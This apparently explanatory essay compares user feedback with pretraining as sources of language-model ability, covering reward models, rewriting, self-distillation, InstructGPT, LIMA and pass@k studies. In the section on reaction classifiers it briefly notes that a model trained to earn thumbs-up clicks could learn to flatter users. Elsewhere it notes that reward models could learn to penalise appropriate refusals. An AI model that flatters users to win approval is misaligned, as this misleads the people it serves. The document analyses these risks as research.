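
With probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, the score is 2.8. This method, called ordinal regression, lets the model learn the order of the levels without assuming they are equally spaced. The final score still treats them as equally spaced because it is the average predicted level.

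Users may object when a model rightly refuses a dangerous request, and a naive reward model would learn from their complaints that refusing was a mistake. Peng and colleagues used a model to look for such cases and corrected about 572 labels, a tiny share of the data. Without these corrections, the smaller of their two reward models recognised appropriate refusals only 29% of the time, compared with 90% with them.

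### Selecting examples by predicted reaction

A developer could plug a reaction classifier straight into reinforcement learning as the reward. Nie and colleagues decided against this after finding several biases in their classifiers:

- Users often ignored a clarifying question and clicked thumbs-up on the final answer, so the classifier favoured long answers over useful questions.
- Many clicked at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. A model trained to earn clicks could learn to flatter.
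- Thumbs-up rates differed between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the classifier could predict well by recognising the activity and ignoring the quality of the answer.
- The classifiers also relied too much on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports a similar problem with a model that predicts "love" reactions. The model's predictions closely tracked the reactions of live users, but it would mostly reward a positive tone if used alone.

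Meta's team used two of its classifiers in rejection sampling, one predicting whether a user would continue the conversation and the other whether the user would give a thumbs-up. In rejection sampling, a model writes several answers to a prompt from recent traffic, a reward model scores them, and the program keeps the best one if it clears a set threshold. The developer then fine-tunes the chat model on the kept answers. The two classifiers added scores to the ranking, but the main score came from a reward model trained on annotators' choices, because the team considered the users' signals too noisy for that role even after heavy filtering.

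Selection is safer than direct optimisation because it chooses only among answers the model already writes. Picking the best of ten answers makes any given answer at most ten times as likely as before. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, since each step starts from the result of the last and small biases can build up over thousands of steps. Repeated rounds of selection can also build up a bias, but the developer can inspect the chosen examples before each round.

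### Rewriting a poor answer

Jin and colleagues' user-guided rewriting turns a complaint, such as the developer's about rows with no date, into a preference pair. A classifier first finds follow-ups that contain feedback. The model then receives the conversation, its poor answer and the complaint, and writes a better answer to the original request. The rewrite becomes the preferred answer, the original becomes the rejected one, and DPO trains the model on the pair. In this example, the model would learn to handle missing dates in its first answer.

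The user doesn't have to supply the solution. In a mathematics experiment, the researchers took 10,000 faulty solutions and simulated users who only pointed to the mistake, with comments such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error". The model had to find the correction itself. The method therefore requires little effort from users, but the model can learn only what it can work out once it has the hint.

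To check that the complaints mattered, the researchers also had the model rewrite answers without seeing either the complaint or its earlier attempt, since a second attempt might be better even without feedback. The rewrites guided by complaints were better, especially at matching the user's tastes.

Rewriting can also make an answer worse, because a user may be wrong, contradict her first request or ask for something harmful. Jin and colleagues therefore discarded any rewrite that a ready-made reward model scored below the original, and filtered the remaining pairs for quality. Without this filtering, most of the method's benefit disappeared.

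The experiment also differed from what a company would do with its own logs, because WildChat users had been talking to ChatGPT and the researchers were training Meta's Llama model. The researchers kept the users' messages but replaced ChatGPT's answers with ones Llama generated from the surrounding context, so a complaint in the training data might not fit the answer it appeared to criticise. A company that trains its model on that model's own conversations avoids this mismatch.

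### Self-distillation from the next message

Many models can identify what was wrong with an answer when given the user's reply. Kleine Buening and colleagues use this ability in self-distillation, which trains the model to answer as if the reply had been available in advance. Their method needs no new answer, reward model or classifier.

In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet." and the user objects that he had asked for YES or NO only. Training then takes four steps:

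1. The program records the probability that the model gave to each token of its answer.
2. It adds the user's objection to the original prompt, with a note that this is a future message that should guide the answer.
3. The model rescores the same answer, token by token, without writing a new one.
4. The program compares the two probabilities for each token and adjusts the weights.

If x is the conversation so far, o is the user's next message, yᵢ is the token in position i and y₍<ᵢ₎ stands for the tokens before it, the signal for that token is:

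Aᵢ = log [π(yᵢ | x, o, y₍<ᵢ₎) / π(yᵢ | x, y₍<ᵢ₎)]

Suppose the comma after YES has a probability of 0.60, which falls to 0.03 when the objection is added to the model's prompt. The signal is log(0.03 / 0.60), or about −3.0, so training makes the comma much less likely in that position. The word YES is still a good answer, and if its probability stays the same, its signal is zero. A thumbs-down would have counted against the whole sentence, including YES.

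During each update, the program holds the rescored probabilities fixed as a target and moves the model's probabilities without the objection towards them. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, on average, the token signals give the same update as directly reducing the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities. After training, the model should give the shorter answer without the objection.

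Messages unrelated to the previous answer mostly don't need to be filtered out, because they produce little signal. When a user asked for an email and then asked what 27 × 4 was, the signals were close to zero. But a request to make an email more formal produced strongly negative signals for words such as "Hey" and "Just".

Self-distillation depends on the model interpreting the user's reply correctly, which smaller models seemed to do less reliably. It also has no built-in way to tell a fair correction from an attempt to steer the model towards harmful answers. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest adding principles to the rescoring prompt so that the model could weigh the user's message against them.

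Old logs are also difficult to use because the method is designed for on-policy data, meaning answers generated by the model being trained. The WildChat answers came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Correcting for this would require the probabilities those models gave to their own tokens, which the dataset doesn't include, so the researchers used an approximation that they acknowledge is biased. A company training its current model on fresh conversations with that model would have on-policy data.

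Researchers have since applied the idea to agents, whose actions get responses from software as well as people. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) points out that such a response shows the consequence of an action but not what the agent should have done instead. In an example from *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026), an agent invents a customer's details, looks them up and learns only that no such user exists. The paper's method condenses what happened later into short feedback for each turn, which concentrates the training signal on the point where the agent invented the details.

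### When self-distillation maximises the user's reward

Preference training usually aims to maximise a hidden reward r(x, y), which stands for how much the user values an answer. Kleine Buening and colleagues connect their method to this aim with two assumptions that they call idealised.

The first concerns the user. She chooses her next message roughly according to the reward it brings her, r(x, y, o), with some randomness:

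p(o | x, y) ∝ p(o | x) · e^(r(x, y, o))

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and p(o | x) is the probability of a message o given x, without knowledge of the answer y. The hidden reward of an answer, r(x, y), is the average of r(x, y, o) over the messages the user might send.

The second assumption concerns the model. When it sees her message, it must revise the probability of each answer as Bayes' rule requires, so that answers that would make her message more likely gain probability:

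π(y | x, o) ∝ π(y | x) · p(o | x, y)

Real models only approximate this at best. If both assumptions hold, the average signal for a whole answer is:

r(x, y) − log Z(x, y)

Maximising this is the same as maximising the hidden reward only under a third condition, that Z(x, y) is the same for every answer to a prompt. Z(x, y) generally changes with the answer, because it is the average of e^(r(x, y, o)) over possible messages o, weighted by p(o | x).

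Suppose, as an extreme case, that answer A is worth 5 to the user and answer B is worth 1, whatever she says next. She prefers A, but her choice of message depends only on how the possible messages compare with one another, so she would send the same messages after either answer. Her replies would reveal nothing about her preference, and the signal would be 5 − 5 = 0 for A and 1 − 1 = 0 for B. The derivation therefore explains why the method might work, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will learn what users value most.

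### Reasons, intensity and differences between users

| Method | What the user provides | Reasons | Intensity | Differences between users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs | A choice between two answers | Lost | Lost | Averaged |
| Reaction classifiers | A click, a copy or a next message | Lost | A few levels at most | Averaged |
| Rewriting | A message that indicates a problem | Partly kept in the rewrite | Lost | Kept if the prompt describes the user |
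| Self-distillation | Any next message | Partly kept in the token signals | Indirect | Averaged in a shared model |

The tenant may have picked the friendlier letter for its tone, for its length, or because it got his landlord's name right. The reward model has to infer the reason from many other choices. If friendly letters also tend to be longer, it may learn to reward length. Meta's team tried to prevent this by filtering out some pairs in which the answers differed too much in length or number of emojis. Rewriting and self-distillation can use the reason when the user states it, but when the user only says something like "no, try again", the model has to infer the reason there too.

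The strength of a person's preference is harder to recover from their choices. Someone who slightly prefers one greeting and someone who has just lost files to a faulty program each contribute one choice, with the same weight. A large gap between two Bradley-Terry scores means that people choose one answer more consistently, not that they care more about it. A low score also doesn't reliably identify a bad answer. When Nie and colleagues looked for difficult prompts by selecting those with the lowest average scores, they got four times too many role-play and romance prompts, because longer conversations systematically scored lower. They instead selected prompts where the scores of different answers varied most.

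In self-distillation, the size of a signal measures how far the user's message changes the model's probabilities. A casual request to drop a comma can produce a stronger signal than a furious but vague complaint. A token's positive signal is also limited, because its probability can't rise above 1. For a token with a probability of 0.60, the maximum is about +0.5, but there is no limit to how negative its signal can get. One objection can therefore outweigh several approvals of the same token.

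A single score for all users hides the differences between them. Jin and colleagues had a model infer the tastes of 5,000 WildChat users from their conversations. It classed 50% as preferring long, informative answers, 36% as preferring concise ones, and the rest as having no clear preference. If each user with a clear preference chose once between a long and a short answer, 58% would pick the long one. A reward model trained on those choices would score the long answer 0.33 higher, and a model trained hard on that score would write long answers for everyone.

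A group's preferences can be inconsistent even when each user's are consistent, and then no set of scores can represent the group. Suppose a third of users rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

Some disagreement between annotators is noise, which large amounts of data can average out. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair of answers. They trained one reward model only on unanimous pairs and another on a single randomly chosen judgement per pair. On test pairs where all three annotators agreed, both models were right about 71% of the time, compared with 67% before training. On test pairs labelled with one random judgement, even the second model, which was trained on such labels, reached only 60%, compared with 59% before training.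 The researchers attribute this to noisy labels, but some of the disagreement may also reflect real differences in taste, which a test on unanimous pairs leaves out.

In a shared model, users with opposite tastes would push the probabilities of the same tokens in opposite directions. One remedy is to tell the model about the user it is answering. Jin and colleagues added a short summary of each user's history to the prompt during DPO. For first requests without any follow-up, they generated 64 answers and ranked them with a reward model that received the same summary. Kleine Buening and colleagues instead trained a model on the replies of one simulated user at a time, and it quickly learned that user's style. This preserves individual tastes, but a company would have to maintain separate weights for each customer.

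## The case that user interactions are worth more

People who hold this view can accept that training loses part of what users mean and still argue that the rest contains information more text would not supply. Interactions reveal the current model's failures on the tasks people bring to it, and they record decisions and standards that people don't otherwise write down. They are also private, and new ones arrive every day, whereas every developer can obtain the public text, so it gives none of them an advantage. Jin and colleagues give the fullest version of this argument, but parts of it come from other researchers and from business.

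### Public text

Chavez (2026), in *Big AI doesn’t care about your data anymore*, writes that AI companies have already trained on most of the public internet and that their next advantage will come from "know-how, not data". Chavez runs a company that sells privacy and consent software, so he gains if businesses worry about what AI companies learn from them. Silver and Sutton (2025), two prominent reinforcement learning researchers without that commercial interest, similarly write in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that developers have used up, or will soon use up, most of the high-quality data that could still improve a strong model. They say that progress from imitating human data is demonstrably slowing, but they give no measurement.

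The argument combines two ideas. One is that useful text has run out, in which case another trillion tokens will add little. The other is that everyone has the same text, so no developer can charge extra for it, even though it may still add a great deal to every model. This second idea is only partly true. Anyone can download Common Crawl, but companies select and clean their text differently and mostly keep the resulting mix private.

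### Failures on real tasks

People write web pages without knowing anything about the models that will later train on them. A page may contain facts that a model lacks, but it does not show which of the model's answers are wrong. A user's correction identifies a wrong answer because the user is responding to something the model has just written. Jin and colleagues call this property "contextual grounding".

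A fixed set of tasks also becomes less useful as the model improves. Suppose a model fails 2,000 of a developer's 10,000 tasks, and after some training it fails only 200. In GRPO, the model learns nothing from a task it gets right every time, because all its answers get the same score. The developer now needs harder tasks, and users will probably bring some, because people try more ambitious requests once the easy ones work. Silver and Sutton likewise argue that an agent will soon outgrow any fixed procedure for generating synthetic data.

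Training data can also differ in form from real work. *PersonaForge* (2026) examined sessions with AI agents from public benchmarks and a company's internal logs. It found that 75.9% of the sessions contained at least two user messages, and the median was ten. Corrections appeared in 38.7% of the sessions with more than one user message. Yet the training data for the company's assistant contained only sessions with one user message, so the assistant was not trained to respond to corrections.

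Jin and colleagues tested whether real requests are more varied than those in annotators' datasets. They took 500 real requests from WildChat and 500 examples from each of two annotators' datasets, turned each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the average distance between pairs within each dataset. The average was 0.865 for WildChat and 0.848 and 0.751 for the other two, so the real requests were the most varied, though one of the annotators' datasets came close.

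Training on real sessions avoids the errors that simulated users introduce. Jackson and colleagues argue that simulating the user is the hard part of building a practice environment for a coding model, because a computer is much easier to simulate.

Simulations of users are improving. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes simulated users that researchers fitted to real interaction histories. These prepared models for real people better than simulated users that followed a fixed description. The conversational format also mattered, since the trained model's average benchmark score fell from 34.0 to 28.2 when the researchers put each task into a single message. These results support the value of real histories, but weaken the case that developers need a constant supply of them. A developer with enough histories to build a good simulation could generate many more conversations without more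 users.

### Unwritten standards

Chavez's "know-how" includes standards that people apply without stating them. Suppose an insurance manager keeps deleting apologies for delays from letters a model drafts, because customers have quoted such apologies in court. Her company's manual doesn't mention this rule. A model might learn it from fifty of her edits, but would not learn it from every insurance manual in the world.

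One edit to a letter would not be enough to show an expert's judgment, since she might have just wanted the letter to be shorter. Some public text, such as programmers' pull requests, also records expert decisions. The case for user interactions is therefore most convincing for work that leaves few public records, such as handling claims or negotiating contracts.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, made a related argument in a June 2026 essay. According to Kanchwala, in *'You Can Never Offload Human Learning'*, he advised companies to stop focusing on choosing the best model and to build "learning loops" that combine human expertise with AI. Companies that follow this advice could keep the benefit of their experts' decisions instead of passing it to the model's developer.

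Much of the know-how that worries Chavez is also in the business accounts that AI companies exclude from training by default. Chavez accepts that OpenAI's models don't learn from ChatGPT Enterprise, but he argues that the company does. In a published study, OpenAI sorted 17 million messages from 1,764 organisations by task and job title and compared them with the organisations' financial results. Such a study could help OpenAI decide which abilities to work on next. This is an advantage of having users, but it is different from training a model on their feedback.

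Chavez's other example is the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had worked on it with AI tools, including OpenAI's Codex. In September 2026, OpenAI announced its own solution a day after Buckmaster posted the pair's results. OpenAI first said it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its tools had helped improve its models. Two days later, after an internal review, it ruled this out for Buckmaster's prompts.

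OpenAI says that rumours of a breakthrough prompted its effort. Chavez concludes that knowing where someone is looking for a result is worth almost as much as the result itself. That may be true, but if OpenAI's account is right, it learned this from rumours, not from interaction logs.

### A private and growing supply

A competitor can crawl the same websites as OpenAI but cannot see ChatGPT conversations. The supply of new conversations is also enormous. Kleine Buening and colleagues note that running models for users now takes more computing than training them. Jin and colleagues expect people to give more feedback once they know models learn from it.

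Feedback on coding agents may become rarer but more informative. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work alone for hours before a user looks at the result, so the user would judge a complete piece of work instead of a single edit.

Private logs give a company an advantage only over competitors whose own logs are worse. Suppose one company has 100 million side-by-side choices from its users and another has 1 million. Both want to know what share of users prefer shorter answers. With n independent choices, the standard error of that share is at most:

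0.5 / √n

The standard error is 0.005 percentage points for the larger company and 0.05 for the smaller one, so both estimates are precise enough. But a kind of request that accounts for one in a million choices would appear about 100 times in the larger company's data and about once in the smaller company's. A very large user base therefore helps most with learning about rare tasks, and adds little to what a company can learn about common tastes.

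### The "era of experience"

Jin and colleagues present learning from users as a core part of the "era of experience" that Silver and Sutton predict. In this era, agents will learn mostly by acting in an environment and observing the results, and the data they generate will eventually dwarf the human data developers use today.

Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system that learned without user interactions. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by mathematicians, then generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning with a program that checks proofs. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

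In the essay, Silver and Sutton also criticize much human feedback. An expert who rates a cake recipe without baking the cake is making what they call a "prejudgement". A model that learns only from such ratings cannot discover strategies that the raters fail to appreciate. Silver and Sutton prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure what happened, such as a student's exam results or a patient's resting heart rate. Users can provide these too, for example by baking the cake and reporting how it tasted.

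By this standard, some feedback in an interaction log is much better than the rest. A thumbs-up that a user clicks seconds after reading advice is close to a prejudgement, because she has not yet tried the advice. If she reports a week later that it worked, that feedback is grounded. A company with a billion users may have many clicks but very few such reports.

Silver and Sutton also suggest how a little human feedback could direct a lot of automatic learning. Suppose a user asks an agent to improve her fitness. A neural network combines her heart rate, sleep and daily steps into a reward, which the agent learns to increase. If she says the training plan leaves her exhausted, the system changes how it combines the measurements. It might process thousands of sensor readings for every comment she makes, but each comment could have a large marginal contribution because it would change what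 the agent learns from all the other data.

### InstructGPT

The best historical support for the case is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-3 models on human examples and preferences to produce InstructGPT. Paid evaluators then compared the models' answers to prompts from customers whose data the researchers had not used in training. They preferred the answers of the InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the GPT-3 model with 175 billion.

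Evaluators preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time when both models had 175 billion parameters. This fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples that helped it follow instructions, so a good prompt could provide part of the improvement without further training.

The feedback training also took little computing power. For the largest model, the reinforcement learning stage used 60 petaflop/s-days, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. (One petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine that does 10¹⁵ calculations a second.) Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks at the time, investing more in this kind of training was more cost-effective than training larger models. This is good evidence that adding human feedback improved models a lot in 2022, but the comparison was with larger models, not with more text.

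The experiment says much less about feedback from users, because the judgements came from about 40 contractors. They wrote example answers and, for the reward model, ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Customers supplied many of the prompts:

| Stage | Training prompts from labellers | Training prompts from customers | Source of the feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating example answers | 11,295 | 1,430 | Labellers' own answers |
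| Training the reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | Labellers' rankings |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | The reward model's scores |

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that a labeller who saw only the prompt could misunderstand what the customer wanted. InstructGPT is therefore strong evidence for the value of human judgement and some evidence for the value of users' requests, but the study did not test users' corrections or ratings.

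Another comparison suggests that the requests were valuable. The researchers trained GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks, using about a million examples from each. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. Public collections tend to contain tasks that a program can grade easily, such as classification and question answering. These two tasks made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

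But the researchers also trained a version of GPT-3 only to imitate the labellers' example answers, and it too did slightly better than the FLAN and T0 models. Labellers wrote 89% of the prompts it was trained on, basing some on the uses people described when they applied for access to OpenAI's models. Apparently, paid workers who knew roughly what customers wanted could write useful prompts themselves.

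The evaluators' preference for the small model also doesn't mean it knew as much as the large one. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. Reinforcement learning lowered scores on several public benchmarks, but mixing pretraining text into the reinforcement learning stage recovered much of the loss.

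### Altman and Brockman on a billion users

In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (March 2025), the interviewer asked which would be more valuable in five years, a site with a billion daily users or the state-of-the-art model. Altman chose the site, which seems to support the case that user interactions are worth more.

His reasons were commercial. He expected all but the most advanced models to become commodities quickly. He saw advantages in a giant internet company, including a subscription to several products and a personal AI that users could take to other services by signing in with their OpenAI account. He did not mention training on users' conversations, and he listed producing the best models as a separate source of value. The personal AI would get to know its user through years of interactions. That could make the user reluctant to switch to a competitor, but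 remembering one person's preferences would not improve the model for anyone else.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made the other statement in September 2026, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. The interviewer asked whether ChatGPT's success with consumers had distracted OpenAI from business customers. Brockman partly agreed, but called the billion users "an investment" that would help "unlock" future models. He then described moving these users from chat to agents that can book tickets or haircuts, so he seems to have meant that OpenAI already has an audience for its new products, which is again a commercial advantage.

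Brockman also conceded that chat is "not necessarily aligned with more intelligent models", because people who use it as a search engine may not benefit from a smarter one. This is a problem for the case, because if users can't tell a stronger model's answer from a weaker one's, a model can't learn the difference from their ratings. A billion people asking simple questions may provide much less useful feedback than a few thousand engineers asking difficult ones.

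### The unused logs

Kleine Buening and colleagues write that developers typically discard the information in user interactions. If so, those interactions cannot explain most of the progress that models have already made.

Jin and colleagues say that feedback in conversations used to be hard to extract, so developers collected fixed datasets instead, and that modern language models are much better at extracting it. If they are right, developers' past neglect of this feedback is not evidence against its future value. The neglect could even strengthen the case, because the first batch of data from a new source may add more than another batch from one that developers have used for years.

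This is a fair reply, but it replaces a claim about what improves models now with a prediction about what will improve them later. Developers may also have had a good reason not to use the data. Meta's team, for example, found the signals from users of its AI characters too noisy to serve as the main reward.

Outsiders also can't verify how much companies discard. The terms of OpenAI and Anthropic allow them to train on many personal conversations, and Cursor already uses live feedback to train its coding model, as Jackson and colleagues describe. Old logs contain the mistakes of older models, so the reply is stronger for a company that can keep training on fresh conversations with its current model than for one that owns only a large archive.

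## The case that knowledge from pretraining does most of the work

If largely unused feedback cannot explain what models can already do, pretraining is the obvious alternative. On this view, a base model already has nearly all the knowledge and skill that users later see, and feedback mostly determines which of it appears in an answer. If so, a few good examples should be enough to make a base model helpful, and rewarding its best attempts should rarely lead to solutions it could not have found before.

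### LIMA and the superficial alignment hypothesis

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this view the superficial alignment hypothesis. They proposed that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely during pretraining, and that later training teaches it which formats to use with people. To test this, they trained Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMa model to imitate just 1,000 example answers, about 750,000 tokens in total, without preference pairs, a reward model or reinforcement learning.

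Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with others on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better in 43% of the comparisons with GPT-4, 58% of those with Google's Bard and 65% of those with DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback. They therefore preferred GPT-4's answer to LIMA's more than half the time. LIMA also did better than a copy of the same LLaMa model trained on 52,000 examples, which is a fairer comparison because both models had the same pretraining.

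None of LIMA's 1,000 training examples was a conversation with several turns. In ten test conversations, 45.2% of its replies were excellent, and the share rose to 76.1% after Zhou and colleagues added 30 example dialogues. Thirty dialogues seem too few to teach a model how to converse, so the researchers concluded that LIMA had learned this in pretraining. They also gave a smaller model up to 16 times as many examples from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, and its scores did not improve.

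LIMA still depended on human feedback. Stack Exchange supplied 400 of the 1,000 examples, and the researchers took only top answers with a score of at least ten from the site's voters. The experiment suggests that a model needs few examples if people have already picked out good ones, and that public websites can provide some of those judgements. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledged that LIMA was less reliable than commercial products and that writing such examples takes a lot of effort.

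### Style and ability

Crowd workers who compare two pieces of travel advice may be judging mainly how well they read. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) studied tasks with right answers. They trained one copy of a Llama model on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 school maths problems. On the maths test GSM8K, the LIMA copy scored 14.7% and the maths copy 46.5%. Yet when they used GPT-4o to judge which copy's answers were better, it preferred the LIMA copy's 84.4% of the time and the maths copy's 0.24%. If users are as easily impressed by chatty wrong answers, their ratings could be just as misleading.

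Formatting errors mostly stopped falling after the first 100 maths examples, but reasoning errors kept falling as more were added. The score P followed a power law in the number of examples D, P ∝ D^(1/b). If b were 5, doubling the examples would multiply the score by about 1.15. Raghavendra and colleagues concluded that the hypothesis is at best an oversimplification. But they also found that the better base model stayed ahead when both received the same training, which still shows how much pretraining matters.

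Vergara-Browne and colleagues replied to such critics that a good score may require little added information even if the best possible score requires a great deal. On GSM8K, their pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% with no help. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the largest model's score to 72.2%. A 151-kilobyte program raised it to 78.4%, and much longer programs added little.

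They also tried their methods on a model with random weights. Its best maths score was 1.1%, compared with 67.6% for the same model after pretraining. So examples that work well on a pretrained model are nearly useless on one without pretraining. But post-training also helped. Their best maths score with the pretrained model SmolLM3 was 58.4%, while its post-trained version scored 82.8%. That post-training had included practice problems for the same test, which may explain part of the gain.

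The 4,358 bits also don't measure how much data a developer would have to collect. The researchers counted only the finished program, not the search that found it. They used the model to compress the examples in the program, so text the model could predict took up very little space.

### How many bits are in a thumbs-up?

A similar count can compare users' ratings with pretraining text. A rating with two options carries at most one bit, and it carries that much only if both are equally likely. If a share p of ratings are thumbs-up, the average information in each is:

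H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

With p = 0.5 this is 1 bit, and with p = 0.9 it is 0.47, because a thumbs-up is then hardly news.

The estimate for the text assumes that each of Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens contains 2 bits that a good model could not have predicted, though the true figure depends on the text and the model. The estimate for the ratings assumes that 900 million users each click once a week for a year, which is surely far too generous, and that every click carries a full bit.

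- Text: 5.9 trillion × 2 = 11.8 trillion bits
- Ratings: 900 million × 52 × 1 = 46.8 billion bits

The text contains about 250 times as much information as the clicks. If 90% of the clicks are thumbs-up, the ratio rises to about 540. Written feedback would narrow the gap, since a 20-token complaint would contain 40 bits under the same assumption.

These numbers support the view that most of what a model learns comes from text, but bits measure how unpredictable something is, not how valuable it is. A random password of 12 letters and digits contains about 71 bits, while the answer to whether a drug is safe in pregnancy contains at most one. Much of the information in the text also never ends up in the model. A model with 32 billion weights of 16 bits each can store at most 512 billion bits, about 4% of the total.

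Ratings are also an inefficient source of information. If users approve of 80% of one model version's answers and 81% of another's, a company needs about 12,600 ratings of each, or about 25,000 in total, before the difference is twice its standard error. All those ratings go toward a single yes-or-no decision about which version is better, which is one bit of information. That decision could still be worth more to the company than another billion tokens of text, if the text mostly repeats what the model has already read.

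### Many attempts at the same problem

If feedback only selects among existing abilities, the base model should solve the same problems as the trained one, just less often. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

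Suppose a test has two problems, and reinforcement learning makes a model much better at one but makes it lose the other:

| | Success per attempt, problem A | Success per attempt, problem B | pass@1 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 2% | 6% | 93% |
| After reinforcement learning | 80% | 0% | 40% | 50% |

With one attempt the trained model is far ahead, and with a hundred the base model is.

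In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, on problems in maths, programming and visual reasoning. The starting models for maths were base models, while those for programming and visual reasoning had already had some post-training. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt, but the starting models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On a maths benchmark called Minerva, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts per problem.

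Because a model might reach the right number by luck in so many attempts, the researchers read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K questions that the base model had answered correctly. For 24 of the 25, at least one solution had correct reasoning. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass every test. The researchers also measured the probability the base model assigned to the trained model's solutions and found that the base model was likely to write them itself, but they checked this on only two competition problems.

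By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's written solutions beat its own base model at every k, so outside information can extend what a base model can do. A user who explains a missing step gives the model something closer to a worked solution than to a pass or fail, so these results are less discouraging for written corrections than for clicks.

Even if reinforcement learning only made existing solutions more likely, users would benefit. Someone who asks a question wants one good answer. They will not read 128 attempts, and often could not tell which was right. In the table, training raises the chance of a correct first answer from 6% to 40%, although it adds no new solution.

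### Solutions the base model did not reach

*The Invisible Leash* (2025) supports Yue and colleagues, finding that current reinforcement learning mostly preserves the base model's range of solutions and seldom expands it. Other researchers have since found exceptions, and some have questioned whether a falling pass@k shows that this range has narrowed.

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain how a model can gain abilities while its pass@256 falls. Reinforcement learning often uses eight attempts per problem. If one of the eight succeeds, the success rate is roughly 1 in 8, and pass@256 is already almost 100%. More practice on that problem can barely raise its pass@256, but it makes the model's answers less varied, so the model can lose rare solutions to other problems. In their experiment, the model trained on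 the same problems 20 times. Between the fifth and the twentieth round, pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

The researchers then followed individual problems that the base model had failed 256 times. Some became solvable during training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. When they trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Since the model had no correct attempts to learn from, training made its failed attempts less likely, which left more probability for approaches it had not tried. A method based on this idea raised pass@256 on a 2025 competition test from 53.3% to 63.3%, but the gain was under half a point on the three other benchmarks.

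A model that fails a problem 256 times may still be able to solve it. If its true success rate is 1 in 1,000, it has about a 77% chance (0.999²⁵⁶) of failing all 256 attempts. Problems that the base model seems to have no chance of solving, but that the trained model solves often, are therefore better evidence of new ability.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports such a case with a family of programming tasks. The base model never wrote a program that passed all the tests, and ordinary reinforcement learning did not help. The researchers first gave partial credit for each test passed, then switched to rewarding only complete success. After a long period of almost no progress, the model suddenly found the key strategy and went on to solve nearly all the tasks. In *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025), a model that works with images could not solve mazes with two turns, even when given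 up to 512 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved about 10% of these mazes.

The partial credit mattered because, under GRPO, the model learns as little from a group of attempts that all fail as from a group that all succeed. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, got around this by using solutions from a teacher. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems near or just beyond the limit of what the model could solve, trained it on worked solutions to them, and then resumed reinforcement learning. Average pass@256 rose to 9.8 percentage points above the base models', while ordinary reinforcement learning left it 0.5 points below. The gain can't be credited to reinforcement learning alone, but it required remarkably few outside solutions.

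### New combinations of old skills

A solution can be new even if every step in it is familiar. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a long solution falls exponentially with its length. A model that gets each step right half the time will solve a 20-step problem about once in a million attempts. If training on easier problems raises its success on each step to 90%, it will solve the problem 12% of the time. Measured by pass@256, the model has gained an ability, but it has only become more reliable at steps it could already do.

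It is less clear whether a model can also learn to combine separate skills. According to *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), reinforcement learning can produce new combinations if the model already has the component skills. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that having the component skills was not enough. Its models could solve the separate parts of a chained maths problem, but reinforcement learning taught them to solve longer chains only if they had first seen examples of two-part chains.

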